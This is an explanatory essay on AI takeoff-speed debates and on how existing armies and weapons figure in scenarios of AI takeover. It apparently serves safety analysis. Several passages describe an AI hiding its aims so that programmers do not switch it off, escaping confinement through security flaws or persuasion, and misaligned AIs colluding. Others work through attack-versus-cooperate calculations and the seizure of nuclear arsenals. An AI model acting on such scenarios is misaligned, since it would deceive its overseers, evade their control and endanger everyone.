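Both men mostly pictured private projects. In *Emulations Go Foom*, posted on 22 November, Hanson described firms racing to sell ems and doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He thought a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but that self-interest would discourage the rich and powerful from wanton destruction, as it always had. He mentioned force only in an aside, listing "hiring assassins or governments" among the ways a leading firm might slow its competitors.

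Shulman thought governments would play a much larger part. He strongly doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. In his scenario, a state that controls much of the world's computing hardware develops ems in a secret project like the Manhattan Project. It scans only skilled people whose loyalty it trusts, and it can test copies of them to destruction. Some ems then run military robots and automated vehicles while others watch the population, so that no human rebellion could succeed. The rest do research at enormous speed. Within days they build new infrastructure and extend the state's control worldwide.

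Other countries could try to bomb the project before it finished, but Shulman noted that an attack would mean nuclear war, just as it would have in 2008. The state's existing warheads would protect its server farms during the short period when an enemy could still destroy them. Missiles restrained whoever was ahead in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology race, but here they protect the leader, so rivals must choose between nuclear war and being overtaken.

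Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and compared him to Dr. Strangelove. His more serious objection was that ems are a cheaper way of doing work, which firms and nations would adopt for profit as they do other cheaper technologies, whereas nuclear weapons are good only for war. He added that war was rare and becoming rarer.

Shulman knew the evidence on the decline of war but thought the causes of that decline would stop applying. A powerful state usually gains more by trading with foreigners or taxing them than by killing them. Once human labour is worth less than it costs to keep a person alive, that reason for restraint disappears, although moral reasons remain. He expected most leaders to begin by disarming everyone else and to kill only where necessary to stop others from catching up. He wanted states to avoid this race through treaties with inspections,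 and thought they would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than leave the technology uncontrolled.

Shulman also used Hanson's own scenario to argue against him. In it, owners regularly delete millions of ems whose skills are out of date. He said that the ems would resist, and that numbers, ability and access to weapons ("e.g., an em military force") often count for more than legal ownership. So either the ems would take the owners' wealth, or the owners would have some way to make ems accept deletion. In the second case, a government could use similarly obedient ems to conquer the world.

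Hanson replied that many ordinary people in history accepted slavery, starvation and early death, and that most of their societies were not totalitarian. Owners could also use milder methods, such as tracking devices in em bodies, or retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. This weakens Shulman's dilemma, because a method can prevent most revolts without being good enough to produce a loyal army. But it doesn't answer Shulman's next question, which was how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead would be to take control of the world. Hanson gave no number and asked for the detailed model behind the fear. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it.

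James Miller added a military race without any fighting. He expected governments to spend trillions on em projects once success looked possible. The American and Chinese armed forces might both prefer that everyone slow down and work on safety, but each would do better by taking risks whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Hanson objected that Miller, like Shulman, took for granted that everyone would assume a total war, and promised a post on the subject.

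### Is "winner take all" a kind of war?

In *Total Tech Wars*, posted on 29 November 2008, Hanson argued that people can describe any new technology as a battle against an enemy. If they believe that the other side wants total victory, they will share nothing, tolerate no dissent at home and put every resource into the struggle. The other side will see this and do the same, so a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. Such a war need not involve fighting for most of its length, since the best strategy may be to grow quietly and turn one's resources into military power only at the end.

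Hanson conceded that a group that made the last breakthrough in modelling brains when computers were already cheap could suddenly become enormously rich, and might turn that wealth into overwhelming military force if it thought it was at war. But he saw nothing in brain emulations themselves that made this more likely than with other big technologies, and he thought careless talk about this danger could help bring it about.

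Yudkowsky disliked the word "war" and preferred "winner take all", which he said did not imply destructive combat or military conflict of any kind. In *Singletons Rule OK*, posted the next day, he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group or system the option of becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense. That group or system might decline the option, or use it kindly.

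He didn't expect a misaligned AI to decline. In a comment on Hanson's post he imagined an AI that has just gained a decisive lead and must choose between two actions. Sharing technology and trading is worth 10 units of whatever it values, and taking over the universe is worth 1,000. It will take over. The numbers are invented, but they also show how little a threat might achieve. Suppose that a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing and that *p* is its chance of success. It should try if

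1,000*p* > 10

which means that it should try whenever *p* is above 1%. To deter this AI, armed forces would have to make its defeat more than 99% certain. If trade were worth 500 instead, a 50% chance of defeat would be enough, so good terms for a cooperative AI could do much of the work of deterrence. The AI can also trade while it is weak and attack later, which is the patient strategy that Hanson had described.

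The comparison begins after the AI has its decisive lead, though, and Hanson's question was how it would get one. Yudkowsky replied by sorting technologies into three kinds:

| Kind of technology | If the competitors keep secrets | If they share |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | One pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Cliffs | One can dominate | One can still dominate after a single further discovery |

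Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling beliefs applies only to steep technologies, because the decision to share changes the outcome only for those. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs. This classification was the most useful thing either of them wrote about war in the debate, because it identifies what they disagreed about. It doesn't show that AI has cliffs, a claim for which Yudkowsky relied on the argument from recursive self-improvement. Hanson was still waiting for a reason to think AI was so different from every earlier technology.

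Hanson rejected the distinction between winning everything and waging war. If everything is at stake, he wrote, it hardly matters whether the winners shoot the losers or let them starve. When Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if he came to believe in large, local jumps in ability, Hanson said he would fight for himself, or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor plan and expected Hanson would actually look for a way to avoid the war.

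Hanson also argued that a project that announces its AI will take over the world is in effect declaring war on everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that he had stabbed nobody and cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson compared the situation to a person stepping on an ant. The ant might call it total war even if the person was barely trying, but a person who announced the plan would be in serious trouble if they had underestimated the ant. If AI can't take over easily, projects that promise a takeover could provoke a harmful conflict for nothing. This point is sound whoever is right about takeoff, because governments act on what they believe, so an AI project could become a military target long before its AI was dangerous.

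### The 2011 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson opposed it. He compared Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" to a Bond villain or Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities on his own island. Hanson argued that real inventors depend on a large economy and that their ideas leak. Even with farming, he said, about half of the spread came from neighbours who copied the farmers.

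Yudkowsky replied that some organisations do keep secrets, such as the US National Security Agency. An audience member asked whether governments might develop AI in secret and so concentrate the power it brought. Yudkowsky was not very worried, because governments had been bad at basic AI research. Hanson thought secrecy made sense during a total war for a technology with strong and immediate military uses, but that states were too inclined to secrecy at other times.

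Another questioner said that however fast an AI thinks, taking over the world by war means mining, building factories and making weapons, and a factory that can build tanks takes a long time to build. Yudkowsky answered with a story about two aliens watching the first humans. One of them is unimpressed, because human brains have no access to ribosomes and so can't grow new limbs or produce venom. But humans went on to build their own factories, far faster than evolution had built ribosomes, and an AI might similarly not need human factories. He mentioned the 72-hour protein service again. At a million times human speed, 72 hours is about 8,200 years of thinking.

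When the questioner asked whether the two speakers agreed about this, Hanson said that they agreed on the answer. He would expect a box with as much mental capacity as the rest of civilisation to be able to do a great deal. He had already agreed that a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future could take over the world, and that a phone-sized one probably could too. So his confidence rested on his belief that no single group would get so far ahead, not on armies or even slow factories. Before the audience voted, he repeated his concession about ems. If computers were already cheap when a group first got an emulation to work, that group could make many fast copies at once, though he thought this order of events relatively unlikely.

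Another audience member asked whether a faster climb from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make a local takeoff more likely. Both speakers said yes, if all other speeds stayed the same. Hanson added that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. The vote before the debate was 45 to 40 in Yudkowsky's favour. Afterwards it was 33 to 32 in Hanson's favour, with many more people undecided than before. Hanson gave his win little weight because he thought contrarians usually won debates of this kind.

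In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky mentioned that they had not discussed how people with biological brains, which nobody could upgrade, would be left behind even if many groups advanced together. He had made a stronger version of this point in a 2008 comment, suggesting that several misaligned AIs of similar strength might make a deal and take over together. So even if Hanson was right that no single AI would outgrow the rest, human armies might still face a coalition they could not defeat.

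## What part did writers of the 2010s give to existing weapons?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the case for a fast or moderate takeoff to a much larger audience than the 2008 debate had reached. Bostrom also wrote more about states than Yudkowsky did, and expected governments to use force to seize or destroy promising AI projects before a takeoff. He thought a superintelligent AI could capture human weapons but would probably have better tools. Writers who gave existing weapons a larger part mostly doubted that the first powerful AI would be so far ahead of everyone else.

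### What states might do before a takeoff

In chapter 5 Bostrom asks whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His comparison with Cold War technologies suggests that a fast takeoff makes this more likely and a slow one less likely. A takeoff lasting months or years could go either way.

Bostrom expected governments to intervene if they saw a takeoff coming. A government would probably nationalise any project on its own territory that seemed close to takeoff. A powerful state might also try to acquire projects in other countries through spying, theft, bribery, threats or conquest. If it couldn't, it might destroy them, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. Ordinary armies could carry out such attacks, and a host country's nuclear weapons would make them much harder.

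All of this depends on somebody noticing a superintelligence project in time. Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for such projects in 2014, presumably because so few people believed that superintelligence was near. He expected them to look harder once respected scientists thought it was. Watching a few well-funded projects would be fairly easy, but preventing all unauthorised work would be much harder, because a small group with ordinary computers might make progress unnoticed.

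In this part of the book, force would be used against laboratories that people still control. Bostrom also discussed what happens if a project gains its lead anyway, and why an AI might use such a lead when the United States did not use its nuclear lead in the 1940s. American leaders could not be sure of winning, had to keep their own side united and would have suffered heavy losses in a war. An AI might have fewer doubts and no internal disagreements, and better technology would reduce the losses from a takeover.

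### The four phases of a takeover

Chapter 6 describes the takeover itself. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for the same reading group as *Superintelligence 6*, lists the six abilities that Bostrom thought would matter most: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom calls one of these a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. By that definition, an AI with a hacking superpower is better at breaking into computers than all the world's armed forces, intelligence agencies and security firms together.

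Two of the six AI "superpowers" listed in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) involve military force. Hacking could let the AI hijack military robots, and technology research could let it create a powerful military force of its own.

In the first, "pre-critical" phase of Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a seed AI that depends on them but becomes more and more useful in improving itself. Soldiers could still shut the project down. In the second phase, the AI does most of the improving and goes through an intelligence explosion, gaining any of the six superpowers it lacked. By the end of that phase, in the words of *Superintelligence*, "the system is strongly superintelligent".

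In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan and hides its aims so that the programmers don't switch it off. If it is on an isolated computer, it escapes by finding a security flaw or persuading someone to help. An army might still do some damage at this point, but nobody would have a reason to send one. Bostrom added that the plan would not be so stupid that people today could see how it would fail.

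In the last phase, overt implementation, the AI no longer needs to hide. It might start with a strike that kills all humans and disables any automated system able to oppose it. Bostrom's example is a self-copying weapon that the AI has already spread thinly around the world and activates everywhere at once. The starting stock could be microscopic, so there would be no arms factory to find.

Bostrom then considered other ways a superintelligence might gain power: hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets, distorting the information people receive, or hacking into weapons humans had built. None of these would require it to invent new weapons. But he thought they might be needlessly slow, because an AI that built its own equipment could use molecular machinery, which works much faster than human minds and bodies. Of the writers of the period, Bostrom stated most clearly that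 an AI could use existing arsenals to take over but would probably not need them.

Bostrom's reason here is speed, and it depends on molecular machinery, as Yudkowsky's mail-order route did. If an AI had to wait ten years for its own machines to work, existing missiles and drones would be the quick option. Bostrom's comparison also does not suggest that human weapons would be hard to capture. An AI that could outwit every security agency on Earth could presumably get into an army's command system.

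The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed an earlier step, the assumption that much more intelligence means much more power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compared a superintelligence's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice and have not conquered them. If Davis was right, an AI could be much more intelligent than any general and still have to contend with existing weapons such as tanks.

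A commenter in the reading group also suggested that an AI brilliant only at planning wars could do its damage from inside a national military. Because it would be working through an accepted institution, people might not be able to stop it until it, or whoever controlled it, had gained power well beyond the army. This scenario requires no molecular machinery and none of Bostrom's superpowers, except perhaps strategizing.

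### How the argument reached the public

*Superintelligence* became a best-seller, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* presented the danger in Bostrom's thesis as greater than that of any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which was suitable for beginners, described a fast takeoff as a point near human level where progress "reaches a critical mass". Popularisers also spent some effort on dispelling the picture of AI and weapons that people had from the *Terminator* films.

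The best example is *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its discussion of superhuman AI begins with a newspaper headline in which Stephen Hawking warns about the rise of robots. The institute says that such articles, usually illustrated with an armed robot, describe exactly the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about, and that they are wrong about consciousness, evil and robots. It argues that a misaligned superhuman AI would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". The AI could beat the financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. If it needed physical work done, it could pay or trick humans into doing it.

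This is good advice for someone who thinks that a program without arms is harmless, but it repeats Bostrom's preference for new weapons over old ones without giving his reason. It doesn't imply that armed robots have nothing to do with the danger, though a reader could easily conclude that. An AI that needs no robots might still use them if an army had built several million and connected them to a network.

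The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* does treat weapons as a danger, on the same page as its list of myths. It describes the two ways in which experts thought AI was most likely to become dangerous. In the first, people program AI to do something devastating. The example is autonomous weapons, and an arms race could lead to an AI war. Designers would make the weapons hard to switch off so that an enemy couldn't do it, and humans could therefore lose control of them. In the second, people give an AI a good purpose and it pursues that purpose destructively.

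The institute thought the first danger existed even with narrow AI, which can do only a limited range of tasks, and would grow as AI became more capable. But it gave no example of a misaligned AI using weapons that people had already automated, which would combine the two dangers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, summarizes the older view on its page *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. MIRI rejects the assumption that governments would have time to respond effectively after deployment. It expects the AI to act covertly until it is confident that a first strike would succeed, as in Bostrom's third phase.

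### States that are nearly equal

Mark Gubrud made automated armies central to the subject well before *Superintelligence*, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is also often credited with the first use of the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, assumed that several countries would develop the new technologies at about the same time, so no state would get a decisive lead and each would have to worry about the others' weapons.

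Gubrud thought that the number of people available had always limited the scale of war. People get tired, make mistakes and "resist being herded into senseless wars". Once computers could replace human brains in mines, factories, aircraft and headquarters, a state could have a war machine that ran itself and obeyed without delay. He stressed that this could happen even if molecular manufacturing proved unworkable, because a fully automated industrial system can in principle build another like it, though more slowly than molecular machines could.

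A late start matters less when machines copy themselves more slowly. Gubrud suggested that molecular systems might copy themselves in about fifteen minutes, so a country that started an hour late would be behind by sixteen to one. If automated factories took six months to double instead, an hour's delay would make almost no difference, and a year's delay would put the country behind by four to one. That would give generals and diplomats time to respond, although Gubrud thought that even an imbalance of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike.

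Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large arsenal even then. Later, he thought, swarms of tiny sensors could find missile submarines, and insect-sized devices could creep onto older weapons and disable them. A state that feared this might build hundreds of thousands of warheads to be safe. He worried that a crisis between nearly equal powers would reward whoever struck first.

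In this paper, the machines obey the states that own them, and the danger comes from those states. Gubrud mentioned the argument that machines would inevitably escape human control, but he was more frightened of a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself". In *How can we limit the threat posed by military robotics?*, Gubrud (2013) judged that fully autonomous robot fighters would need much more sophisticated AI than the drones of the time had.

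### AIs that might lose

Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would want to acquire resources and preserve itself, whatever its final goal. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Carl Shulman (2010) replied that these drives are less threatening in a misaligned AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but might well fail than in one that is sure of winning. The weaker AI is less likely to succeed and also has less motive to try.

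In a simplified model that Sotala takes from Shulman, an AI attacks if

P × S + (1 − P) × F > C

where *P* is its chance of success, *S* is the value it puts on success, *F* is the value of failure and *C* is the value of continuing to cooperate. Rearranging this gives the chance of success above which an attack is worthwhile:

P > (C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose that success is worth 100 to the AI:

| Situation | C | F | Attacks if its chance of success is above |
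|---|---|---|---|
| Modest terms for cooperating | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Generous terms | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Modest terms, heavy penalty for failure | 20 | −50 | 47% |
| Humans will probably delete it anyway | 2 | 0 | 2% |

In this calculation, armed forces can lower *P* by being hard to defeat and lower *F* by threatening retaliation. They can also make the AI less likely to cooperate if it thinks they are about to destroy it, because cooperation is then worth almost nothing. Shulman's own suggestions were to build AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy and to make credible commitments that narrow the gap between cooperating and winning.

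Takeoff speed determines how long existing armed forces matter. An AI that expects to be much stronger next week has little reason to attack or bargain now, since it can wait until *P*, its chance of winning, is close to 1. The period in which the outcome is uncertain would last days in a fast takeoff but could last years in a gradual one, and the size of a country's army would matter throughout those years.

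### Catastrophe without world domination

Kaj Sotala, who worked on AI risk with funding from the Foundational Research Institute, objected to the habit of discussing one scenario at a time. A scenario is easy to dismiss when every step in it has to happen, and Sotala thought the risk was a set of alternative scenarios. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described three ways AI could gain power too fast for people to react, and a fourth in which power moves gradually to AI systems because they do the work more cheaply. An AI that had become powerful gradually might still find a way to gain power suddenly later.

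In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala dropped the requirement that an AI be able to take over the world. Alongside Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, he defined a "major strategic advantage" as being strong enough, through technology or otherwise, to put humanity at risk of a catastrophe. He counted as catastrophic anything that could do serious harm worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the process would have a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

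This lower threshold makes existing weapons relevant again. Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI would need no molecular machinery to do this, and no superhuman ability beyond whatever got it into that position. People might put it there themselves, and Sotala lists several reasons why, including profit, competitive pressure and confidence that the AI is safe. Even an AI that was officially confined and only gave advice could be in control if its advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

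Sotala also considered what would encourage an AI to act while it was still fairly weak. Allies might protect it from retaliation, and so might control of a human organisation that nobody could attack without enormous harm to bystanders. An army or a nuclear command fits that description well. But if the AI relies on the human economy for electricity and spare parts, a nuclear war would ruin it too, which gives it a reason to prefer targeted attacks. This restraint weakens as people automate more of the economy, because the AI then needs human workers less.

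Competition between AIs can give one of them reason to attack even when it will probably fail. Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of succeeding today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there's a 90% chance that a rival moves first in the meantime. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it should attack now. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems reason like this and do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them, so the outcome would be terrible even if a human army won every war.

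Sotala agreed that a fast takeoff was possible and would leave people the least opportunity to respond, but he denied that the danger depended on it. The weakness of his approach is that listing alternative routes doesn't show how likely each one is, and the combined probability of many unlikely routes may still be small.

### Weaker AIs and cruder weapons

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger made the most direct challenge to the neglect of armies. They wrote that researchers typically assumed the first superintelligence would be "infinitely stronger than any of its rivals", and so had paid little attention to self-improving AIs arming themselves. On that assumption, the first superintelligence could win with interventions too small for most authors to call military. Turchin and Denkenberger cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky for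 the assumption, and replied that it holds only under certain conditions, including how fast AIs improve themselves and how far apart the competing teams are.

They illustrated the second condition with a calculation. If 1,000 teams each succeed at a random time in the same year, the second succeeds about eight hours after the first. But they admitted that most real teams were not working on general AI. With only ten teams, the average gap would be about a month, long enough for a week-long takeoff to finish before a second team succeeded.

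The gap could also grow or shrink afterwards. Bostrom expected it to grow as further improvements became easier, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that progress in intelligence might follow a logarithmic law, so that the second AI would catch up. In the equation dy/dt = m·yᵖ, where *y* is an AI's ability, the outcome depends on *p*. Suppose ability starts at 1, *m* is 1 per year, and the second AI is three months behind the first. If *p* is ½, the leader is 19% ahead after a year and only 4% ahead after ten. If *p* is 1, the leader permanently stays 28% ahead. If *p* is 2, the leader is twice as capable after nine months and about 24 times as capable four days before the equation gives it infinite ability. Only the last case looks like the world without rivals in which armies are irrelevant.

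Turchin and Denkenberger thought an early AI with rivals would be more violent than a superintelligence, because it would lack the means to take over subtly. An AI with advanced nanotechnology could probably take over without killing anybody. An early AI with little time might have to provoke a nuclear war or release a simple biological weapon to stop its competitors from catching up. The slower the takeoff, the more such AIs there would be and the more they would invest in destructive hardware. States would also have their own AI by then, and a smaller difference in power could mean a more violent conflict.

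They also reported a view of Yampolskiy's that contradicts Bostrom's ranking of the options. Yampolskiy thought an AI would be unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because people would see it, and would probably seize existing nuclear weapons or make very small and sophisticated ones instead. Bostrom had compared the options by speed, but an AI trying to avoid discovery would care more about what it has to build.

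Some of the paper's thesis is true almost by definition. Turchin and Denkenberger count as militarisation the creation of any instrument able to kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, so tiny robots that quietly alter people's brains would qualify. Their more interesting claim is about real armed forces. An AI that rebels early has to escape its makers and improve itself at the same time, with everyone against it, whereas one that works with its makers has their help and fewer enemies. The makers who most want power over the outside world are likely to be military. So they expected the leading AI to come from a project in which soldiers and the AI pursued world domination together, and the AI could turn on its partners after they had won.

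This assumes that a military project would be among the leaders. They conceded that private companies were ahead at the time, but thought governments could take over civilian research once its military value was obvious, as the United States did for the Manhattan Project. They expected armies to hand over more work to AI anyway, starting with drones and going on to targeting, logistics and strategic planning. They regretted that AI safety researchers had become embarrassed to mention Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, because this had led researchers to underestimate powerful AI that an existing armed force builds and that never improves itself.

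## What is the case for a gradual takeoff, and how has it fared?

Gubrud's scenario of nearly equal states and Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario of rival AIs both depend on no project getting far ahead of the others. Gradualists, who expect this, usually point out that economies and technologies have mostly changed in steps small enough for competitors to follow, and they see no reason for AI to be different.

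### Growth modes and sudden jumps

Robin Hanson took his evidence from the last two million years of world economic growth, which he divided in a 2000 paper into three "growth modes", long periods in which output doubled at a fairly steady rate.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times |
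| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

If a fourth mode sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. This growth would be gradual only in the sense that everybody grows together. Hanson was careful about how much the pattern proves, since it includes only two transitions and estimates of hunter-gatherer output are mostly guesswork.

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, looked for inventions that had equalled a century or more of progress at the previous rate on measures such as explosive power per kilogram. By 2020 the group had found ten clear cases. The most dramatic was the atomic bomb, which equalled several thousand years of earlier progress in explosives. The others included a superconductor from 1987 and the Pyramid of Djoser.

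The group found only ten jumps, even though it looked where jumps seemed likely. But three of the ten were weapons: the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile and the Paris Gun, a German cannon that shelled Paris from about 120 kilometres away in 1918. So sudden jumps are rare in general, but a good share of them have been in military technology.

Grace (2018) also collected the arguments for a jump in AI near human level. She found none of them very compelling, though she noted that many people who had thought hard about it disagreed. She thought taking over the world was possible without a jump, but less likely.

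### Someone will have built a slightly worse version

*Takeoff speeds*, which Christiano published on the same day as Grace's post, gives a reason for the pattern. Anyone who can build a remarkable machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year. The worse one would still be worth a lot of money, so somebody will have built and sold it. By the time an incredibly powerful AI exists, the world will already have had several years of nearly-as-powerful AI.

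Christiano also expected a slightly worse AI to provide almost as much military capability as an incredibly powerful one. The first superintelligence would therefore face armies that already have the previous year's AI, and it would need to be much better than that AI to beat them. Yudkowsky instead pictures it facing ordinary armies without such AI.

That depends on armies using last year's AI. Software companies adopt a new model within days, but the F-35 took fourteen years to go from its main contract to its first squadron. If AI improves every few months and a defence ministry buys it every few years, the armed forces could be many versions behind the laboratories even if progress there is smooth.

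Christiano was never certain. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### What each side conceded in 2021

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this online. Yudkowsky's main reply was that smooth progress can still cause a sudden change in the outcomes people care about. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year and nobody can measure it well. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 changes all of society, even though the rate of progress is the same.

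The writer Gwern Branwen made a similar point about GPT-3, an early large language model. Its score on a standard test of text prediction was roughly on trend, but no one could tell from the trend which score would make a model useful. This is a problem for armed forces, because a general can watch a benchmark rise steadily for years without knowing which score corresponds to an AI that can find missile submarines.

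Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the step from chimpanzees to humans. The number of neurons in the brain roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimps with little gain in ability, but after it quadrupled again, humans developed mathematics and guns. Christiano admitted that this was awkward for his view, but answered that evolution had never selected for technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. He argued that AI companies constantly select for usefulness, so they would already have made any easy tenfold improvement.

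Yudkowsky agreed that because people are trying to make AI general, its generality should rise along a somewhat different curve from the one evolution produced. But he saw no reason to expect that a nearly general AI with a tenth of the impact of a fully general one would come first.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about self-improvement. Christiano wrote that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but thought the gap might be a month, or possibly an hour, because humans had needed only 10,000 years to get from mediocre improvements in their thinking to barely being able to build AI, a very short time on an evolutionary scale. Astral Codex Ten tried scaling 500 million years of evolution to the sixty-odd years since AI research began, which turns 10,000 years into about half a day. It called the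 comparison very forced, which seems right. Its better objection was that research laboratories already have interns who do much of the work and can't do the rest, so AI could do two-thirds of AI research for some time before it did all of it.

In a September 2021 comment, Yudkowsky also conceded that deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, had scaled up and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in his 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson's side could count this in its favour, because the progress came from many groups training bigger models, not from a program rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson, that reality can be more extreme than he argues.

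In the same comments he said he was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would go on to reach superintelligence. The further an AI fell below that level, the less sure he was, though he thought weaker AI might still improve a great deal just from extra computing power. Years of steadily better products are therefore compatible with his view. Astral Codex Ten complained that the two men's predictions look the same until the end, since one expected steady growth and the other expected steady growth "until we suddenly die".

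Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard, solving five of the six problems. By their odds, that is evidence of at least two to one for Yudkowsky, although a surprise in mathematics is very different from an intelligence explosion.

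Forecasters moved a little towards Yudkowsky at the time. On the prediction site Metaculus, the probability that Christiano's growth test would hold fell by about four percentage points to 69%. In a small reader survey running from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median rose from 5 to 7.

### Four years of ordinary use

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have had four years of steadily improving AI in ordinary use, which is much closer to what Christiano described than to a powerful AI emerging suddenly from a basement project. The usual measures of AI show changes in the rate of progress but few sudden jumps. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started training models to reason at length before answering.

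The one candidate for a jump in AI progress is Mythos, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single step there, with the same rate of progress before and after. When Mowshowitz includes Anthropic's internal models, the pattern is a general acceleration instead.

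That weakens one part of Christiano's argument. The slightly worse version may exist for months before anyone outside the company can use it, leaving the public, and possibly the defence ministry, with older AI than the company itself is using.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to benchmark results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about fifteen employees.

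METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

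Most of the published numbers concern tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. The other evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

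The result surprised close observers. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's warning threshold for AI-driven progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

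A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast the researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the total, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
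2. Better algorithms need both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to go up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of this, keeping up the pace might take about 10 times the labour.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside. The argument depends heavily on the second step. If experiments matter more than labour, the same doubling requires an even larger speed-up of the researchers, and further gains become harder.

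Epoch AI got a much less impressive result when it asked AI to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch judged the results against a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

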